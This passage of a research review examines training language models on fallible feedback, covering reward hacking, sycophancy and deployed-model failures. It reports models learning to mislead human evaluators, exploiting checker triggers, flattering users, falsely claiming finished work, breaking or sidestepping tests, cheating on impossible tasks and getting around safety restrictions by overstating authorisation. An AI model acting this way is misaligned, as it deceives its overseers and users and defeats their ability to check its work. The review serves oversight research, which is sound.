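|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| Writing database queries (BIRD) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| Following instructions and refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

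Supervised fine-tuning worked about as well as it had for Burns and colleagues, who tested only short answers. The student beat its supervisor in all four set-ups but performed much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

DPO then improved the student little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons on school maths with perfect ones, DPO improved the same student, so the method itself worked.

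They trace the failure to the penalty. With perfect comparisons, a weak penalty gave the best results because it let the model change a lot. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, and the model improved only under a strong one. But a strong penalty also stops the model from unlearning the mistakes it picked up from the demonstrations, so a developer with poor feedback has to accept either overoptimisation or those mistakes.

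Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to edit the training data:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions it did not train on, so that it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the data per round and starting with the judge's most confident choices.
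5. Fine-tune the original base model from scratch on the edited data, then repeat.

This beat DPO in all four set-ups, though only modestly. Over six rounds on school maths, both methods scored between roughly 35% and 38.5% with the 2-billion-parameter supervisor, and between roughly 66% and 72% with the 7-billion-parameter one. Replacing demonstrations without consulting the judge made performance worse, so the comparisons were necessary. The poor feedback therefore contained useful information that DPO failed to extract.

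Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, taking one to two minutes for each, and then compared pairs of answers, taking 30 to 60 seconds for each pair. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest. Another worker later replaced this answer with the model's, which explained the machine-learning method. In each of two rounds, workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence in more than 20% of cases.

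Refinement again did better than DPO, but this time DPO helped at first. With a weak penalty the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and with a strong one it improved slowly. Ye and colleagues think the comparisons were fairly reliable because answers to such instructions are easy to judge even in a hurry. The human test is therefore weaker evidence about systematically wrong feedback than the tests with small models are. GPT-4o also did the final scoring, so the result depends on how that model rates answers. DPO is only one way of learning from comparisons, and the standard method with a separate reward model might have done better or worse.

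### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimisation makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They measured how often people approved the model's answers, and how often those answers were correct, before and after reinforcement learning.

In the first task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (QuALITY) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for difficult problems (APPS). Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write tests for it. Each task had 250 questions, and correct judgements earned a bonus.

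The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about these passages and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

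| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

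The programmers were no less careful when they evaluated the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on each one than they had on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied on those tests. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself.

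Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for the reading task. Training cut each passage to a few hundred tokens (word fragments), although the average passage has about 5,000. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never received the passage. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

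Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage, switching to Llama 3.1 and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments.

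The original researchers defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that a reward model that isn't shown the passage represents a person who has no time to check it.

That is a real problem, but it makes the reading task a poor test of the baseline, which relies on the model having more knowledge than its judges. In this experiment the model usually couldn't determine the answer, so it could only raise its score by sounding convincing. The rerun suggests that an imperfect reward can still improve accuracy when the model can find the correct answer and the judge can see the evidence.

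The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the reward was a pair of simple tests, so the result shows what happens when a model optimises against a shallow check, not whether a reward model trained on human labels would be as shallow. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising against poor feedback is risky in general. This risk has appeared in production with models trained on user feedback. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

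### Random rewards that seem to work

Much of the later research replaces the human judge with a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can corrupt these rewards in known ways, as they did with labels in the fine-tuning experiments.

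The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is rewarded, its advantage is about 1.7 and each of the other three has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes the rewarded answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

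Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain what random errors do to this signal. They multiply it by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where a false positive is a wrong answer that gets a reward and a false negative is a right answer that does not. With both rates at 20%, J is 0.6, so training moves in the right direction at a slower pace. If J is zero there is nothing to learn, and if J is negative training favours wrong answers. This is the same condition that Natarajan and colleagues found for classifiers, where the two error rates must add up to less than one.

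A reward assigned by coin flip has a J of zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that coin flips greatly improved one popular model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on a standard set of 500 maths problems (MATH-500):

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer believed to be wrong | 24.1 |
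| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. Even the Qwen model gained little from the uninformative rewards (−0.4 to 4.5 points) on a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than its training data.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Training with the coin flips raised the share of answers containing code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training.

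To explain how random rewards could favour any habit, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.80 can gain up to 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.05 can gain only 0.01. Updates from random rewards should cancel out, but with clipping they may favour what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the improvement was no longer consistent.

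Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that stronger models suffer less when wrong answers are rewarded by chance. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

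*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, so they must depend partly on the model being trained and not only on which answers happened to earn rewards.

The baseline needs controls, because a model that improves after training on poor feedback may have improved for reasons unrelated to the feedback. A revised summary of *Spurious Rewards* from February 2026 warns that such gains may not be genuine improvements in capability. The problem affects most of this research, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

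### How much error training tolerates

Training tolerates many random errors in the rewards, as long as the rewards are still informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. For code, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that Qwen3 8B stayed within about one point of clean training with up to 20% noise, and within about two points at 30%. They caution that their data are also compatible with larger losses.

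Some models are less robust. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

Wrong answer keys do more harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' experiment, which came from the model itself, were correct. Once these were removed, training on wrong answers was no better than rewarding the format alone, and it left the model 8 to 10 points below one trained on correct answers. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

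Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made, which is the closest these experiments come to the baseline's real situation. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, the database-query collection, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to correct for noisy rewards did not reliably help. The error rate also casts some doubt on Ye and colleagues' BIRD results, because their "correct" demonstrations came from the same collection.

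The difference between flipped rewards and wrong keys can be explained by which answers the model can produce. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong keys that match an answer the model sometimes gives from those that don't. If the answer key wrongly lists 417 and the model never answers 417, no answer earns a reward and the question is wasted. If the model sometimes answers 417, training reinforces the mistake. Wrong keys drawn from the model's own mistakes are therefore especially harmful, and human misconceptions that the model absorbed in pretraining would be harmful for the same reason.

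Moderate amounts of incorrect feedback may do little damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, with up to 30% of the answers replaced, the model performed nearly as well as when it was trained only on correct answers. The exception was Llama on maths, which learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones.

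### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The errors in the opening example were systematic, and the model could produce them at will. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors in sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is never in doubt. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with a checker that was perfect except for one planted fault:

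| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Randomly rejects or approves some answers | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, until the model drops the format |
| Approves answers that are nearly right | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Approves anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

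In one comparison, Gupta and Joshi report final figures of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". A correct solution can start with "Certainly", so the model kept most of its arithmetic ability and simply stopped improving once every answer earned a reward. To use "python", the model began writing code that it couldn't run, followed by invented output. Correct working became rare, and the reward no longer favoured it.

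The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Complete collapse could occur even when false positives were very rare at the start, because the model made them common. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how often the model already produces the trigger and how much reward it gains by doing so. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

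These faults were artificial, but models also learn to exploit natural ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve replies opening with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

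A developer would notice empty answers immediately, and a person judging medical advice is unlikely to reward them. That person may well reward confidence or an invented study, though, and nobody would notice that problem at a glance. All these experiments also use tasks with known answers, so the researchers could see accuracy fall while the reward rose. On the tasks the baseline is meant for, they would see only the reward.

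### Where optimisation and fine-tuning differ

When errors are random, the results match those for plain fine-tuning, which still works with a moderate share of them given enough data. In both cases, the errors also do more harm later in training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* reports that accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled questions rises together at first, but that accuracy on the wrongly labelled ones later falls behind. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in plain fine-tuning, where students first improved on their supervisors' labels and then began to copy the errors.

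A fine-tuned model that copies its labeller perfectly is as wrong as the labeller and usually no worse, but optimising against a judge can produce answers that are wrong far more often than the judge is. In the opening example, the judge was 95% accurate on ordinary answers, yet picking the candidate it rated best out of 100 gave a wrong answer almost every time.

The direction of the errors also matters more in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, where calling a good answer bad and calling a bad answer good are both simply wrong labels. When a checker rejects a correct answer, the model can often find another way to express it that the checker accepts, but rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives did more damage even when the errors were random. In an experiment on code with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when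 most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with no errors. The lay readers' errors in the medical study were mostly false positives, so their labels would be particularly risky to optimise against.

Measuring the judge's accuracy before training is therefore not enough. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. They recommend measuring error rates on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training. With a reward model built from human labels, that means asking people to judge new answers, which training has by then selected for winning approval. Someone more reliable than the original labellers would have to check those answers.

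## Evidence from deployed systems

The AI assistants that people use every day were trained partly on fallible human judgements, so their successes and failures are some evidence about the baseline. But developers also train these assistants in many other ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused those successes and failures.

### Assistants that outperform their raters

Assistants now do many things that few of their raters could. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement that *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that collection. Most people who rate chatbot replies couldn't follow these problems, let alone solve them. A model that had only learned to imitate its raters would not get this score.

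Fine-tuning on noisy human labels probably contributed little to the maths result, because developers can reward correct answers to maths problems automatically, without human labels. The announcement attributes the result to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks AIs are especially good at AI research because companies try hard to make them so and because results are fairly easy to verify.

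OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ordinary ChatGPT updates are trained. OpenAI first fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and please users. An assistant could therefore surpass its raters because of the reward for correctness, or because an expert or another model wrote good examples.

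Success on tasks whose answers can't be checked would be better evidence for the baseline, but it is harder to establish. The English version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a research head at Harvey, a legal AI company, who praises the model for noticing unsupported assumptions in legal work. OpenAI chose the quotation, and an expert's impression is the kind of judgement whose reliability is in doubt.

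### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them more than the facts justified. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few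 days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

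The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked. If users prefer agreeable replies, those replies earn more reward in training and also score higher in the test. The expert testers' doubts were more useful because they came from a different source.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

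This is a clear case of a systematic error in human feedback reaching a product, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI describes the role of the reward based on them only as likely, and its accounts include no comparison with the same update without that reward. They also omit what the primary reward signal consisted of. If it came largely from paid raters, the episode would suggest that some human judgements can limit the errors in others.

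OpenAI could act within days because people notice flattery. Users would not have complained about a false medical claim that they already believed.

### How sycophantic are today's models?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared human advisers with 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. A language model judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers ignored replies that took no clear position.

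| Prompts | Number | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writer the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing deception, illegality or other harmful acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The 87% is correct only if the reported gap of 48% on general advice is in percentage points. That seems right, because the average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to the paper's headline figure of 49%. The figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues kept only posts where the community had voted against the writer. A randomly chosen person would sometimes have taken the writer's side. The gap on general advice is a fairer comparison, although some of the affirmation there was probably deserved.

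In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In this and two related experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted them more.

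If a developer had used these participants as labellers, their ratings would have rewarded the replies that misled them. The Reddit voters had no stake in the conflicts and judged the writers much more harshly. So users' feedback on their own conversations may contain an error that outside raters would largely avoid, and a developer could reduce it by changing who gives the labels.

However, users do not always prefer more sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions across 30 tasks, such as investing money or estimating probabilities. About 62% of an ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the way the person was already leaning. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised that share to 77%, and people found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. Users may like roughly the amount of validation they already get. If so, training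 on their approval would stop short of extreme flattery but would not remove existing flattery.

Sycophantic advice also did less harm than experts expected. The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that sycophantic advice would push these people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The advice was slanted but still carried useful information. Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not test whether this holds for personal conflicts, because they compared two kinds of AI reply and had no group without AI.

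Longer conversations give a model more chances to give in to pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight widely used models with a simulated user who sends five messages and applies pressure, for instance by insisting without new evidence. The models tended to give in. The test is harsher than ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of every scenario and, where only one had caused another model to fail, kept that one. A single faulty clause was also enough to fail a reply. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but tended to make them cold and dismissive of what the user was going through.

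There is little sign that newer models are much better:

- Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. The researchers had to change the model that did the scoring partway through, which could hide a small trend.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise was statistically reliable but small, and the newest generation was no better than the oldest.
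- Anthropic's own audits point to a slight improvement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites average scores of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, from about 4,000 automated investigations of each.

Human labels may be only part of the cause of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. One study used preference optimisation and the other used supervised fine-tuning. Better labels alone might therefore not remove sycophancy.

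### Work that looks better than it is

Flattery is easier to spot than a report that exaggerates what a model has done. Greenblatt described many such reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), drawing mainly on heavy use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. On very difficult tasks they also cheated without making this clear in their write-ups. The problems were worst where results were hard to check with a program.

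In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to run tasks asynchronously. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

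Greenblatt repeatedly found that the models rarely reported a problem unprompted but usually acknowledged it when asked. This suggests a failure of elicitation, in which the models had the relevant knowledge but training had failed to make them volunteer it.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the first copy's write-up often misled the reviewer. Runs in which the model cheated could look better to the reviewer despite accomplishing less. In Greenblatt's summary, AIs are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful, especially on work that is hard to check.

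Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. The curation notice for *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on LessWrong, a forum where the post also appeared, explains the mechanism. Training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. If it can't, both earn the same reward, and apparent success is usually easier to produce. The same explanation applies to the laboratory experiment in which programs got better at passing evaluators' simple tests. But the grader of a commercial model may be a person, another model or a program, and Greenblatt does not know the mix. The observations therefore support the general worry about poor feedback more than the claim that human labels are at fault.

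Greenblatt's experience is not typical, since it involved pushing models to the limit of their abilities, often with no human watching for long periods. But other users reported similar trouble in more ordinary work. One wrote that Opus 4.6 broke a test several times a week and then called it a "pre-existing failure" without checking. Another quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to help write a paper. Schwartz said Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to look smoother.

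The most substantial disagreement in the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* came from an employee of an AI company, who accepted the observations and had come to think the problem was more common than they previously believed. But the employee still considered current models "pretty aligned", because they do not appear to scheme, seek power or strategically cover up their mistakes. In the employee's view, the models follow crude habits that training happened to reward, and these are easier to detect than a deliberate plan. Greenblatt mostly agreed, with less confidence about some models. The employee also concluded that AI safety researchers spend too much effort on scheming compared with scalable oversight. Both sides describe models that underperform on hard-to-check work, which fine-tuning on noisy human labels is supposed to handle, and that mislead people about it.

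Several people attributed some of the failures to limited ability instead. A model that forgets half its instructions may honestly believe it has finished. Greenblatt concedes that many cases are ambiguous, but it is hard to explain by inability alone why models readily admit a fault when asked.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year on tasks as demanding relative to the models' abilities, but thought they would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. This difference would be expected if the quality of grading causes the problems.

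### What the developers' tests show

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing tests they ran before release. Some of these tests overlap with Greenblatt's complaints. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces Anthropic's figures for how often its models cheated on a set of tasks:

| Model | Default | With a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
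| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Greenblatt gives the same 20% for Mythos Preview and explains that the tasks were impossible to complete honestly, so the rates are far higher than in normal work. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, small differences mean little. The newer model was much better at following an explicit instruction not to cheat, but without that instruction it cheated as often as the older model.

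In later cards, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, although its overall behaviour was slightly worse than that of Opus 5. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model got around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

An audit like this can count a false claim only if the auditor can tell that the task is incomplete. So it measures the part of the problem that is easier to check, where Greenblatt expected improvement anyway. Greenblatt also suspects that developers tune their models to the tests they have, and found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 noticeably worse in use than their system cards had implied.

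OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra give some support to that suspicion. In a test built to resemble an earlier security incident, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to zero. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that in realistic work settings the rate fell only by a factor of two or three, which is a real but much smaller improvement. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

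### What observation cannot settle

Outsiders do not know how much of a model's training came from human labels, who gave them, or how heavily developers weighted them relative to other rewards. A model's success on a hard question could come from pretraining, automatic checking or expert demonstrations. Its sycophancy could come from raters, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or the tendency of people to agree with each other in the text it learned from.

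To separate these causes directly, a developer could train the same base model twice, once with the baseline alone and once with everything else added. No developer has released such a pair. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of assistants trained with and without production human labels, but Anthropic scored them with another reward model.

None of this evidence includes errors that nobody notices. Suppose an assistant makes 10 mistakes in every 100 answers and users notice 8 of them. If the next version makes 9 mistakes and users notice only 3, complaints fall by more than half although the answers have hardly improved. A developer that relied on complaints would conclude that its training was working, and outsiders who saw the same figures could not correct that conclusion.

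## Tests of methods that replace or improve the labels

The baseline's weaknesses justify abandoning it only if another method does better on the same tasks. Some alternatives use no human labels on the hard task, while others are meant to make those labels more accurate. Researchers have tested both kinds but have rarely compared them with fine-tuning on noisy human labels.

### Training on easy questions

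Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on easy examples, which people can label reliably, and relying on transfer to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, made it look promising. They took four sets of questions, ranging from primary-school science to university physics, and divided each into easy and hard by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. They then gave Llama-2-70B either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. Their measure was the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

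SGR = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

PGR measures progress from the weak supervisor, whereas SGR measures it from the untrained model. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. Trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results, so the model wasn't just learning the answer format. Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. With worked examples in the prompt, SGR on university science questions was 74% when the examples came from eighth grade in US schools (about age 13) and 57% when they came from third grade.

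One test by Hase and colleagues comes close to a direct comparison with the baseline. They assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones did. Training on easy questions also usually gave better accuracy when all the labels were correct but hard ones cost twice as much.

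These experiments used at most 320 training examples, which probably favoured the easy labels. A developer with thousands of hard labels could make up for random errors, but not systematic ones.

A later check was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how hard each question was for language models, using the results of thousands of them and a formula from educational testing:

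P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the question's difficulty equals its ability, and a 12% chance when the difficulty is 2 units higher. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped mainly on neighbouring levels. It helped less on more distant levels, where models sometimes did worse than with no training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did poorly on the harder half.

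The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Kordi and colleagues found almost no relation between what people find hard and what models find hard. They argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer because their "hard" questions included many that are easy for models. The criticism is fair, but human difficulty is more relevant to oversight because it determines which questions people can label. Kordi and colleagues also used models already trained to follow instructions, and they compared each result with the same model before further training, not with one trained on the hard questions. Small gains could mean that there was little left to elicit.

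The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, on graph-based planning problems, training on small graphs improved results on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning transferred best. Kordi and colleagues also cite work by Sun and colleagues (2024) in which models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but reward models trained on easy problems could still judge harder ones. A developer might therefore do better to train a judge on easy examples than a problem-solver.

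### Bootstrapped prompting

Among the simpler alternatives to internal coherence maximisation that Shrivastava and colleagues tested in January 2026, bootstrapped prompting labels data about as accurately without any fine-tuning:

1. Ask the base model to label each example, with no worked examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight examples with these labels into a prompt, and have the model label the data again.
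3. Use the new labels for a longer prompt, with up to 128 examples.

Bootstrapping also takes far less compute than the coherence search. Each step of the search runs the model on every example labelled so far, so labelling 1,000 examples takes at least 500,000 runs. With Llama 3.1 70B, the search took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

These methods may look good partly because the tests are easy. On picking the more helpful and harmless reply, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a percentage point of a prompt with gold labels. The model apparently needed the example mainly to see what the task was. Labels mattered more on school maths, where accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with gold ones. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge,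 because a popular false belief could mislead them.

### Three harder tests

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Shrivastava's, built datasets to test this worry. They tried bootstrapped prompting and several linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) makes two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and looks for a direction in the activations that gives them confident, opposite scores. Another probe uses the direction in which such pairs vary most. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. None of these methods used labels from the hard task.

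The first challenge was a feature more salient than truth. The researchers took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer. In the others, the marked solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. Mentioning the professor cut most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and the different tense by less than 2.

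They also used data in which the competing feature was already present:

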